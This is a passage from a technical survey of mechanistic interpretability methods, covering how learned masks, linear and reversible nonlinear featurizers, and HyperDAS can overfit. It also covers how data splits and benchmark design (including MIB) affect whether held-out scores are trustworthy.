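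The formula is still useful for comparing how much different design choices raise the bound. With 110 examples, choosing 16 features from 32,768 instead of 4,096 raises it only from 0.69 to 0.80. Trying all 32 layers adds just 3.5 to $\ln M$. Leaving the number of features free raises the bound far more than either. Halving the gap takes about four times as many examples.

Small datasets may harm learned masks over connections. Mueller and colleagues compared a learned edge mask with attribution methods, which use gradients to estimate each edge's effect separately and then keep the highest-scoring edges. They measured how far each circuit's behaviour was from the whole network's, where 0 is best and random circuits score about 0.7. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the learned mask scored 0.03 on the two-friends task and a leading attribution method scored 0.02. On the colour task, the mask scored 0.20 and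 the attribution method 0.08. We would expect this larger gap if a shortage of examples harms a joint search over edges more than it harms separate estimates, but the colour task might also have been harder for the optimiser.

### Masks without a trained mechanism

The noise calculation assumes that the features contain nothing useful. Earlier work on masks showed that selection can also produce a useful computation that training did not put there. Zhou et al. (2019) and Ramanujan et al. (2020) took networks with fixed random weights and trained only a mask that removed some of the weights. The resulting *supermasks* turned the random networks into working image classifiers.

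This is a problem for anyone who finds a subnetwork by training a mask and concludes that the original network contained a mechanism for the task. *Break It Down* (2023), which studies whether networks solve tasks by combining subroutines, therefore repeats the mask training on randomly initialised models as a control.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) introduced *subnetwork probing* in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. The method learns a mask over the weights of a pretrained language model and measures how well the remaining subnetwork performs a language task. They compared the trained model with one whose main layers they had reset to random values, and with another whose word embeddings they had reset as well. An ideal probe would score high on the trained model and low on the other two.

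Cao, Sanh and Rush also measured how much freedom the mask had by counting the bits needed to write it down. Each mask entry takes one bit, so letting many weights share an entry reduces the total. Since $b$ bits allow $2^b$ masks, the count is the union bound's $\ln M$ in different units. A mask over 4,096 features takes 4,096 bits, or about 148 if it must select exactly 16 features. A mask with a separate entry for each of 100 million weights would take 100 million bits, and limiting the gap to 0.1 would then take about 3.5 billion examples under the union bound. They plotted accuracy against bits, which shows how much of a score depends on the mask's freedom.

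The opposite extreme is a mask fitted to a single input. To explain one prediction, researchers remove as much as they can without changing the answer. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull et al., 2020) warns of *hindsight bias* in such explanations. A search that starts from the answer can find parts that are removable, but the network may still have used them on that input.

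In their sentiment-classification experiment, for instance, the method learns both a mask over hidden states and a baseline, a vector that replaces whatever the mask removes. When they fitted both to one example, the mask removed every hidden state at every layer, because the baseline had adapted to that example and could produce the prediction by itself. Taken at face value, the mask would mean that the network needed none of its hidden states.

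Their remedy is *amortisation*, which means training a small network on many inputs to predict each mask from the hidden states, instead of optimising a mask separately for each input. The network has to learn a rule that works across the training set, so it can't fit each example independently. It can still overfit, but testing it on held-out inputs can detect that. This test isn't available for a mask optimised on a single input, because the mask doesn't apply to any others.

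### Changing the examples

If a mask depends on accidents of its training examples, a new sample should produce a different mask. Three recent studies tested this on circuits. They used attribution scores or step-by-step pruning instead of masks trained by gradient descent, so their rates of instability may not apply to DBM. But they all used a limited set of examples to decide whether to keep each component or edge.

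Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed attribution scores for the edges of two models on ten different samples of the training data. A positive score means the edge helps the model do the task, and a negative score means it hurts. Scores were positive on some samples and negative on others for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on the two-friends task and 6.5% of edges in Qwen2.5-0.5B on the colour task.

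They then filtered out unstable edges by *bootstrapping*, drawing new datasets of the same size from the original with replacement. They kept an edge only if a confidence interval around its mean score lay clearly on one side of zero. On validation data, this improved task performance in all six combinations of model and task, but in four of them it also moved the circuits further from the full network's behaviour, perhaps because some of the discarded edges belonged to the mechanism. The gains were smaller on test data, where the filter combined with a better way of assembling the edges beat the standard method in four cases and lost in two. GPT-2's result improved from 2.93 to 3.18 on validation data, but only from 2.49 to 2.51 on test data.

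The filter is also more lenient than it looks. The spread of an edge's score across bootstrap samples already estimates how much the score would vary with new data, but Nikankin and colleagues divide it by the square root of the number of samples. With ten samples, this makes the interval about a third as wide. An edge whose mean score is one standard deviation above zero could therefore pass, even though its score would be negative in roughly one sample out of six.

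Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use a stricter rule that comes with a proof. They delete each example with probability $p$, run any circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if the method selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, with an allowance for sampling error. This decision then stays the same, with 99.9% confidence, for every dataset within

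$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. Their usual settings for images, $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, give $r=1$. Protection against five edits at the same $\tau$ would require deleting about 89% of the examples in each run.

On 100 ImageNet classes, the certified circuits in the image classifier ResNet-101 averaged 95% accuracy with 34% of the components, while ordinary circuits averaged 83% with 70%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers find hard, the certified circuits scored 94% and the ordinary ones 60%. But the full network gets only 7% of those photographs right, so the circuits are clearly not reproducing what it does. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that predicted "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. Some of the improvement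 may come from removing the competing answers.

The results for GPT-2 avoid this problem because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. On the original distribution of the two-friends task, both circuits reached 100% accuracy, but the certified circuit used 13% of the edges and the ordinary one used 30%. On shifted prompts for a harder version, the certified circuit reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for an ordinary circuit of almost the same size. For these results, Anani and colleagues tuned the settings for each task and reported the best, which probably makes the certified circuits look a little better than they are.

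A certificate of this kind protects against dependence on a few examples, but not against a correlation that runs through most of the dataset. If nearly every crocodile photograph shows water, a component that responds to water will survive the deletions just as well as one that responds to teeth.

### When different circuits do the same job

The largest of the three studies found a lot of instability that made almost no difference to performance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. A sequence of unrelated words ends by repeating its first five words, and the model has to predict the word that followed them the first time. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from all four mixed. For each model and condition, the researchers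 drew three independent samples and extracted a circuit from each, for a total of 75.

In the smallest model, about 70% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band, compared with only 21–27% in the largest. But a circuit from one sample performed about as well on test data from another, with the ratio of the two accuracies ranging from 0.990 to 1.017 across the five models. Circuits that had overfit their samples would have lost accuracy on the new ones.

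Differences between the bands were no more meaningful. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. Edges that appeared for only one band helped the other bands almost as much as their own. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuit's accuracy on their own.

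To check that this negative result did not simply reflect insensitive tests, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks on a task with two rules. In six of these networks, they confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference in all six. The tests compare connections between whole components, so they could still miss specialised features within a component.

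The circuits were not fully interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because rarer words produced larger circuits. That seems plausible, but a circuit that lacks edges needed for rarer words is still a narrow fit, even if the network uses the same mechanism for all bands.

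The way researchers score a circuit can hide overfitting. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those that the search rejected. In the largest model, this looser rule raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. A test of a mask should keep exactly what the mask selects.

### Reading an unstable mask

Redundant features can make a mask unstable even if it hasn't memorised the training examples. Suppose ten features carry the same variable, each adds one unit to the change in output, and it takes four units to change the answer. Any four of the ten are enough, so 210 different four-feature masks score perfectly on every example. A sparsity penalty pushes gradient descent towards one of these masks, and small differences between training samples determine which. Two masks picked at random from the 210 share only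 1.6 features on average.

If a mask selects different features when trained on a different sample of prompts, a researcher can't claim that the selected features are the only ones the network uses, or that the unselected ones are irrelevant. A held-out test can check separately whether the mask memorised its training examples. If masks trained on two samples both score well on held-out examples from each, they are interchangeable.

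A common way to handle instability is to keep only what most runs select. In the Pythia study, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points because the circuits had a shared core surrounded by variable extras. In the example with ten equivalent features, a majority vote would keep none of them, because each appears in only 40% of the masks. Reporting how often each feature was selected is better. If the penalty is working, features that never matter should have selection rates close to zero, so a rate of 40% would mark all ten as worth testing together.

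## Deep invertible featurizers and the cost of expressiveness

DAS learns a rotation, which can isolate a variable only if the network stores that variable in its own linear subspace of the hidden space. If the network stores it in another way, DAS will score badly however many pairs it trains on, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the variable isn't there. Nonlinear featurizers can find such variables, but they can also score well when the network doesn't represent the variable at all.

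### Encodings that a rotation cannot separate

Suppose a network stores two digits in one entry of its hidden vector, with the second digit divided by ten, so 7 and 3 become 7.3. A second entry is unused and stays at 0. The base is $(7.3, 0)$, and the source is $(2.8, 0)$, which holds the digits 2 and 8.

Swapping only the first digit should give 2.3, so the first entry has to fall by 5.0. But the two vectors are only 4.5 apart, and a swap along any set of directions moves the base by at most that distance, so no rotation can make the swap. A mask over the raw entries also fails, because it swaps either both digits or neither.

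Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found encodings of this type in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. They called these encodings "onion" representations because the network stores each item at a different magnitude, like layers, instead of in a different direction.

The digits need a nonlinear featurizer because they share a direction, but a curved arrangement of values is not enough to justify one. As further evidence for nonlinear encoding, Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. But a circle lies in a plane, so DAS can capture it with two directions. Olah and Jermyn (2024) similarly note that linearity depends on how a feature adds and scales, so a linear feature can have several dimensions.

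### How a reversible network works

Most neural networks can't serve as featurizers because they have no exact inverse. Sutter and colleagues used a *reversible residual network*, a design that Gomez and colleagues introduced in 2017 so that deep networks could train without storing all their intermediate states. Each layer splits the vector into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and makes two additions:

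$$b'=b+f(a),\qquad a'=a+g(b').$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are small learned networks. To invert the layer, subtract in the opposite order:

$$a=a'-g(b'),\qquad b=b'-f(a).$$

The first subtraction needs only $a'$ and $b'$, which we have, and gives us $a$. The second uses $a$ to recover $b$. Neither step requires inverting $f$ or $g$, so they can be any functions.

One layer can separate the two digits. Let $f$ return the digit after the decimal point, and let $g(x)=-0.1x$. For the base, $b'=0+3=3$ and $a'=7.3-0.3=7$, so the features are $(7,3)$. The same calculation gives $(2,8)$ for the source. Swapping the first feature gives $(2,3)$, and inverting the layer gives $b=3-3=0$ and $a=2+0.3=2.3$, so the result is $(2.3,0)$, which no rotation could produce.

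A full rotation of a 16-entry vector has only 120 free parameters. For vectors of this size, Sutter and colleagues mainly used ten layers with functions 16 units wide, which is about 5,000 weights if each function has a single hidden layer.

### Why a perfect featurizer always exists

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues concerns an algorithm and a network that solve the same task. It rests on five assumptions:

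1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for a transformer, the standard design for language models, if its weights are random and its arithmetic is exact. The proof covers the states of all tokens in a layer taken together.
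3. From every layer, each possible output is reachable from at least one hidden state, without a tie. Some language models may violate this for a few rare tokens.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a feature of its own, in the right order, with at least one feature per layer left over.
5. The network gets every input right.

Under these assumptions there is a featurizer with which every interchange intervention gives the output that the algorithm predicts, so IIA is 100%.

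The salmon pair shows how the proof works. The featurizer first gives every hidden state a tag, which it writes into each feature. (The proof allows a state's tag to differ between features, but this example uses the same one throughout.) There are only countably many hidden states and uncountably many real numbers, so each state can have its own tag. Say the base gets the tag 0.31 and the source 0.77. Each feature now identifies the input by itself, so it also determines everything the algorithm would compute from that input, including the position of the correct option.

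If the first feature stands for the position, swapping it gives $(0.77, 0.31, 0.31, \dots)$. No input produces this vector, because its features identify two different inputs. The tagging therefore doesn't determine which hidden state the vector maps to when the featurizer is inverted, so we can choose a state from which the network outputs C. Such a state exists by the third assumption, and because the network is continuous, all states close enough to it also lead to C. This gives uncountably many states to choose from and only countably many mixed vectors, so each vector can have its own state and the featurizer stays invertible. For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer, using the spare feature to keep track of the base.

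This featurizer is a lookup table, so it doesn't require the network to have computed the position of the answer. If the algorithm had predicted A, we would have chosen a state that leads to A. A rotation doesn't allow this choice, because $h_b$, $h_s$ and the directions determine the vector that goes back into the network.

Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting, since it requires perfect information about both the hidden states and the rest of the network. A thousand inputs form a million ordered pairs of base and source, and the table needs an entry for each. The entries follow no rule, so knowing all of them would not help with a new input. The theorem therefore proves that a perfect featurizer exists, but not that gradient descent can find one or that a featurizer fitted to some pairs would work on others.

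### Trained featurizers on the equality task

To see what gradient descent does find, Sutter and colleagues returned to the task of judging whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. Each object is a vector of four numbers. Their network has three hidden layers of 16 units and is almost always right. They tested three algorithms:

- **Both equalities:** work out whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, then compare the two answers.
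- **Left equality:** work out only whether the first pair matches, then get the output in one further step.
- **First argument:** copy the first object, then get the output in one further step.

For each algorithm, they compared a learned rotation, the ten-layer reversible network, and raw units chosen by a greedy search. They trained on 1,280,000 interventions and computed IIA on 10,000 others.

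For the first two algorithms, the rotation scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. A researcher would conclude that the equalities are easy to reach in the early layers and harder later. With the reversible network, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. Every score rose or stayed high, but the more expressive featurizer had removed the evidence about where the network stores the variable.

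The reversible network also reached high IIA when the equality network had random weights. The most complex featurizer reached more than 80% IIA in the first layer with the both-equalities algorithm in the best of five runs, while guessing would give about 50%. There is no reason to expect an untrained network to compute equalities, so the featurizer must have done most of the computation. As the equality network trained, simpler featurizers also began to reach high IIA.

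For the first-argument algorithm, by contrast, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of featurizer, although the theorem suggests that a perfect one should exist. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues looked at the training score, which never rose above 55% with the usual 1,280,000 training interventions but passed 99% with only 1,000. The reversible network had enough capacity to memorise 1,000 interventions but not 1,280,000.

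They also found no sign that the equality network had lost the first object altogether, since none of the 1,280,000 inputs they tried shared a hidden state with another. But the network had moved some states very close together. In the third layer, the nearest states with the same two equality values were about 0.0003 apart, while the nearest states with different values were about 0.015 apart, or 45 times as far. For the raw inputs, the second distance was only about twice the first. To recover the first object, a featurizer has to magnify the tiny differences that remain in the hidden states, which takes capacity.

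This makes the 50% score hard to use as evidence against the algorithm, because a larger reversible network might raise it, as one did for the other two algorithms.

### Trained featurizers in language models

For language models, Sutter and colleagues used the two-friends task. Their algorithm determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses that order to pick a name. They applied it to the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter models had learned the task.

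The reversible featurizer reached perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. It also matched the algorithm to the two smallest models after full training, but less accurately. Training therefore made these two models harder to match, even though they had not learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models saturate late in training, when their hidden vectors concentrate in a few directions and become harder for the featurizer to separate.

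They followed the largest model through training and varied the depth of the featurizer:

| Featurizer | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Reversible, 8 layers | Near perfect throughout, including before any training |
| Reversible, 4 layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy, and nears perfect only at the end |

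The model starts to get the task right around step 3,000. The linear score reflects this change, but the eight-layer score does not, because it was already near perfect at step 0.

These results go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. More importantly, all the scores come from held-out data, where a lookup table would fail. The trained featurizers must therefore have learned some rule that carries over to new examples of the same kind, though not to sentences with unfamiliar names. Sutter and colleagues leave open what makes this generalisation possible.

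The random models suggest that the featurizer may be solving the task itself. Even a random network passes on most of its input, so a deep featurizer can read the order of the names from the hidden vector and store it in a few features. Because it is trained through the later layers, it can also learn which changes to the hidden vector make the model output one name or the other. A held-out test can't detect this, because a featurizer that has learned the task will also do it on new sentences.

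Comparing IIA with the model's accuracy without interventions is a partial check. If IIA is much higher, the featurizer is probably contributing part of the computation. Sutter and colleagues found that even a rotation, which is a linear map, sometimes had higher IIA than the model's accuracy.

Dropping the pairs that the model gets wrong, as Mueller and colleagues do, does not replace this comparison. If the score considers only the two names in the sentence, a random model picks the right one about half the time, so it gets both base and source right on about a quarter of the pairs by luck. A featurizer that scores 100% on all pairs would also score 100% on the pairs that remain.

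### The shared-task results

Nonlinear methods have also improved benchmark scores in trained models. The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition based on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, and Hirlimann, Liu and colleagues (2025) entered two extensions of DAS for locating causal variables. Arad and colleagues, who organised the competition, report large gains on RAVEL, a set of prompts about attributes of cities. The aim is to swap one attribute, such as a city's country, without changing its continent or language.

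These are the IIA scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 53% (62%) | 47% (53%) | 47% (57%) |
| DAS | 75% (83%) | 58% (64%) | 63% (70%) |
| DAS with tanh | 84% (89%) | 70% (79%) | 72% (79%) |
| DAS with a feed-forward network and tanh | 83% (89%) | 70% (78%) | 72% (79%) |

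The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The more complex method first sends the features $x$ through a small network:

$$h=\mathrm{GeLU}(W_u x),\qquad \hat{x}=\tanh(W_d h),$$

where $W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices and GeLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative numbers.

The test set has 1,000 examples, so the standard error is about 1.5 points at a score of 70%, and sampling noise can't explain gains of 8 to 12 points. But these gains did not appear on every task. For the carry digit in addition, the tanh method averaged 53% and DAS 54%. On the colour task, the feed-forward method raised the average for the option position from 77% to 81%, which is about two of the 50 test questions.

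The extra network in the more complex method barely improved results on RAVEL, where tanh alone did just as well. If the gains came from expressiveness alone, we would expect the more expressive method to do better.

The interpretation of the gains depends on where the nonlinearity acts. According to Arad and colleagues, the feed-forward network is present only during training, which makes sense because such a network generally has no exact inverse. If the swap at test time uses only the learned rotation, the 83% is a score for a linear featurizer with a better training procedure. It would suggest that ordinary DAS had not found the best directions, but it would not be evidence that Llama encodes continents nonlinearly. If a nonlinearity remains at test time, the featurizer may have computed part of the answer. Arad and colleagues don't specify whether the tanh remains in the simpler method,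 so anyone who builds on these scores should first check the submitted code.

Arad and colleagues themselves warn that nonlinear featurizers can locate almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have, and ask for more controls to establish that the variable belongs to the model and not to the featurizer. The competition scored only IIA, so its results could not establish this.

### Letting a second network choose the swap

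A method can be very expressive even if each of its swaps is linear. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, wanted to avoid searching by hand through all the token positions where a concept might be. They trained a *hypernetwork*, a network whose output configures an operation on another network, to choose both the positions and the directions. For each pair of prompts it works as follows:

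1. The hypernetwork takes in a description of the concept, such as "the country of a city", along with the hidden states of the language model on the base and the source.
2. It scores every combination of a base token and a source token, and decides which source token, if any, should supply the swap at each base token.
3. It produces a vector $v$ and reflects a learned set of directions with the matrix $I-2vv^{\top}/(v^{\top}v)$. Reflection preserves lengths and right angles, so the result is still a valid set of directions for DAS.
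4. It swaps the hidden vectors of the chosen tokens along these directions.

In ordinary DAS, all pairs share the same directions. We saw that, under a linear approximation, one direction can fit the signs of at most $d-1$ arbitrary pairs. This limit no longer applies if the directions can change from pair to pair. The hypernetwork also receives both prompts as input, so it may be able to compute the answer and then select a swap that produces it.

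Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL with Llama3-8B, using 128 of the 4,096 possible directions. The *cause* score is how often a swap changes the attribute it should change, and the *isolation* score is how often it leaves other attributes unchanged. Averaged over both scores and five kinds of entity, HyperDAS reached 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for a version of DAS that was trained on both goals but always swaps at the entity's last token.

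During development, the hypernetwork did learn to get a perfect isolation score without finding any directions for the attribute it was told to swap. Suppose the base prompt asks which country Vienna is in, and the instruction is to swap the latitude. The right answer is still Austria. Because the hypernetwork had access to both the prompt and the instruction, it learned to make no swap when they referred to different attributes. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding every token of the base prompt from the mention of the attribute onwards.

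A second problem came from the soft choices that gradient descent requires, which let the swap blend the states of many tokens during training. At test time, Sun and colleagues allow each token at most one partner, and they add a penalty during training to prepare the hypernetwork for this. They compared three strengths of the penalty on prompts about occupations. All three versions scored about 94% with blended swaps, so we can't tell from that score which version had found a real location. Without a penalty, the hypernetwork copied a single source token into most of the base tokens. With too strong a penalty, it mixed all the hidden states, and it failed completely when each token was limited to one partner.

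The third safeguard is symmetry. If a token holds the country of a city, it should be the right token both to copy from and to copy into. The best-scoring version of HyperDAS violates this. For city names of three tokens, it nearly always copies from the last token of the source and usually writes into the second-last token of the base. Sun and colleagues also trained a version that treats the two prompts alike, and it preferred the last token for both:

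| Version | Cause, cities | Cause, verbs | Average over all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at a fixed token | 55.8% | 74.3% | 76.0% |
| HyperDAS, asymmetric | 70.8% | 93.0% | 84.7% |
| HyperDAS, symmetric | 76.9% | 42.3% | 76.9% |

The symmetric version of HyperDAS loses almost all of the average gain over DAS. Asymmetry is a reason not to treat the 84.7% as a measure of how well HyperDAS locates concepts, though it doesn't prove that the swaps are artificial, because a model might store a fact at one token and use it at another. On cities, the symmetric version had the better cause score, so the gain there is more convincing than the gain on verbs.

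The hypernetwork seems to depend only partly on access to the prompts. When Sun and colleagues cut the connections through which it attends to the language model's states, the average of the two scores on cities fell from 82.4% to 76.1%, compared with 66.9% for fixed-token DAS. So more than half of the gain over fixed-token DAS remained when the directions depended only on the description of the concept, although the choice of tokens still used the hidden states.

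The test prompts did not appear in training, but the entities probably did. The training and test sets for Nobel laureates each contain 928 people. A hypernetwork could therefore have learned facts about particular entities, and testing it on entities absent from training would show whether it did.

### Choosing how much expressiveness to allow

Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly. Their Pythia results are the best argument for this, because only the linear score followed the model's ability to do the task. They say they find this intuitively persuasive but can't justify it formally. Using only rotations also makes a low score ambiguous, because the variable could be absent or the network could encode it nonlinearly.

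Where a nonlinear encoding is plausible, their alternative is to study how accuracy varies with complexity. This means fitting raw units, a rotation, and reversible networks of one, two, four and eight layers to the same pairs, and reporting all the scores. For the Pythia model, reporting only the highest score would hide the effect of training. The untrained and fully trained models look the same at eight layers but differ with fewer layers, and the depth needed for a perfect score falls as training goes on.

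Interpreting such a curve still takes judgement, because there is no theoretical rule for how many extra layers a gain of ten points justifies, and the number of layers is only a rough measure of complexity. Researchers who train classifiers on hidden states have had the same problem for years and have developed several measures, but none has become standard. Comparing the curve with one from an untrained copy of the network helps, since a featurizer that scores equally well on both networks is clearly too expressive for the question.

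A more specific hypothesis can also reduce the freedom of a nonlinear featurizer. In the example of the two digits, if we guess that the network stores the second digit at a smaller scale, the featurizer only has to learn that scale. A featurizer with one free number can't store a table of answers, so a high score on held-out pairs would be much stronger evidence than the same score from a ten-layer network. A low score would rule out only that hypothesis, because the featurizer would miss any other encoding.

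## Splitting the data and keeping the test set clean

A held-out score is evidence against memorising only if the test examples had no influence on the featurizer or mask. Such influence comes more often from prompts that appear in both training and test pairs, or from choices researchers make after looking at test scores, than from running gradient descent on test pairs, which researchers rarely do.

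### The order of the steps

1. Run the network without any intervention and keep the prompts it answers correctly.
2. Split the underlying items, such as questions or sums, into training, validation and test groups.
3. Form base–source pairs within each group.
4. Train the featurizer or mask on the training pairs.
5. Choose the layer, the number of directions and every other setting by the score on the validation pairs.
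6. Score the chosen version once on the test pairs.

Filtering can come before splitting because it depends only on the network's answers without a swap. It must not depend on the results of a swap. For instance, dropping the pairs where a swap produced gibberish would remove failures from the score.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) describes data of this kind. For all but one of its tasks, each training set has 2,048 examples, half of which the network answers correctly. The 10,000 training pairs are a random sample of the roughly one million possible pairings of those 1,024 correct examples.

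The item in step 2 is whatever the prompts have in common. Mueller and colleagues phrase each sum in up to six ways, and all the phrasings of one sum belong in the same group. In their colour task, some sources replace the noun in the question with a noun from another question in the same split. For the two-friends task, they divide the names, places, objects and sentence templates into four separate groups before generating sentences, so even the ordinary test set has names that are not in the training set.

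A comparison of two models should use only the prompts that both models' filters keep, because each filter keeps different ones. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, one version of a model finished its step-by-step answer on all 192 problems used to train a classifier, but another finished only 125. The study therefore compared how much step-by-step reasoning helped the two versions on only the 290 problems that both had completed in both prompt formats. Otherwise, a difference in scores could mean that one version was tested on easier problems.

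### Why splitting after pairing leaks

Suppose a researcher forms random pairs from 100 prompts and puts 300 pairs in the training set and 50 in the test set. Each prompt appears in about six training pairs, and only about one test pair in 200 would contain a prompt that training had not used. The test set therefore probably consists entirely of new pairings of prompts already used in training.

We saw that a direction can give each prompt its own value, which the prompt keeps when it appears in an unseen pair. Suppose the variable is the carry digit, and a direction uses quirks of the 100 prompts to separate those with a carry from the rest. It will get a high score on test pairs built from those prompts, but it would fail on new prompts.

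Biologists who predict whether two proteins interact have the same problem. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* follows Park and Marcotte, who sorted test pairs by whether both, one or neither of the proteins had appeared in training. *Predicting synthetic lethal interactions using conserved patterns in protein interaction networks* recounts that models scored significantly better on test pairs whose proteins had also appeared in training.

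Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, identify one cause. Some drugs appear almost only in positive pairs, so a model can learn to predict "yes" for those drugs regardless of the other member of the pair. Baselines that used only each item's share of positive pairs matched leading models under ordinary random splits, but fell close to chance when every item had equal numbers of positive and negative pairs.

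Interchange interventions allow a similar shortcut. When the causal variable is the answer letter, the predicted output depends only on the source prompt. A direction that has memorised a source prompt can push the output towards that prompt's letter, whichever base prompt the source is paired with.

Ahmadian and colleagues prefer balancing to a split with no shared items, because they think such a split loses too many examples, especially when each example combines three items. This loss matters much less for interchange interventions. Pairing the colour task's 260 questions freely would give 67,340 ordered pairs, and splitting the questions first would leave 19,340. But the 110 training questions alone would still give 11,990 pairs, far more than the 300 or so that Mueller and colleagues used, and the lost pairs would not have added any new questions.

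Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, report a case where the overlap is easy to see. They looked for circuits that make a model expect a living agent after "The victim was examined by the" but an inanimate cause after "The victim was blinded by the". For each noun, they paired every verb of the first kind with every verb of the second, so the same sentence beginning recurs in many pairs. They used 500 pairs to find each circuit and the rest to evaluate it. They acknowledge that a split with no shared words or no shared sentence frames would be a stronger test.

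Their method scores edges by attribution, which is less able than DAS to memorise individual prompts, so the overlap may have made little difference to the evaluation. But the overlap weakens one of their checks. Circuits from three different discovery samples shared 80–100% of their edges, but those samples probably had many nouns and verbs in common.

### What counts as fitting

Researchers choose the layer, the token position, the number of directions, the seed, the weight of the sparsity penalty and the length of training, because gradient descent doesn't set them. If they keep a setting because it raised IIA on some examples, they have fitted it to those examples.

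The number of combinations grows quickly. *Internal Causal Mechanisms* describes a search over layers, several kinds of token, and numbers of directions in powers of two. For a 32-layer model, a full grid with four token positions and 12 choices for the number of directions would have 1,536 combinations.

Punzo and colleagues compared several measures of success before choosing the average score of about 450 animate nouns minus the average score of a similar number of inanimate nouns. Comparing measures is good practice as long as the comparison doesn't use the test pairs.

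Researchers also select the hypothesis. Someone who tests three algorithms and reports the one with the highest IIA has made a selection, even if each test was a separate project. Revising an algorithm because it failed on the test set turns that set into validation data, so the revised algorithm needs a new test set. A field can gradually do the same by reusing a few tasks. Mueller and colleagues mention this risk and included two multiple-choice tasks in their benchmark because few or no researchers had studied them.

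### How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is set up

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues has four splits for most tasks. Researchers train on the first, tune on the second, and can test on the third, a public test set, as often as they like. The fourth is a private test set for comparing methods on a leaderboard. The last column shows the 95% interval for a method that gets 90% of the test examples right, calculated with a formula explained below.

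| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test | Interval at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 79–96% |
| Two friends | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 88–92% |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 88–92% |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 88–92% |
| Science, easier | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 | 88–92% |
| Science, harder | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 | 87–92% |

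Their appendix gives 10,000 examples for each test set of the two-friends task, which would make its interval narrower.

#### Why there is a private test set

A researcher who checks the public test set after every change is using it for validation, even if they never train on it. Researchers can't check the private test set directly. To get a private score for a causal variable, they upload the trained featurizer, its inverse and the code that picks the token positions, and the benchmark's organisers run the evaluation. This slows selection but can't prevent it, because anyone who submits 32 versions and keeps the best has selected on the private set too.

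Mueller and colleagues scored circuits on both test sets. For their leading attribution method, the distance between circuit and network differed by at most 0.01 between the two sets, on a scale where random circuits score about 0.7. So there is no sign that they tuned this method to the public set.

Comparisons have to use the same test set for every method, and the tables of the benchmark's 2025 competition don't seem to. Arad and colleagues label their circuit scores as private, but the rows for the older methods match the public scores in the original benchmark paper. This mismatch can change which method appears better. On a measure of how well circuits do the two-friends task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the entry of Nikankin and colleagues scored 1.71. That is higher than the 1.63 listed for the leading attribution method, but lower than that method's private score of 1.73 in the original paper.

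#### What filtering removes

For each question in the colour task, the benchmark uses sources that move the answer, replace the letters with random ones, or do both. Qwen2.5-0.5B correctly answers all the sources that only move the answer, but just 52% of those that only change the letters and 60% of those that do both. If the filter removes individual pairs, 50 test questions leave 50 pairs with a moved answer, 26 with random letters and 30 with both. If it removes a question whenever the model gets any of its sources wrong, which the description also allows, between 6 and 26 questions remain.

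A high score then describes only the prompts that passed the filter, and some of those may have passed by luck. In the animacy study, GPT-2 passed the filter on 49.5% of pairs, and random guessing would pass it on 25%. If GPT-2 reliably got some pairs right and guessed on the rest, about a third of the pairs that passed would have been lucky guesses.

#### How the choice of sources affects the score

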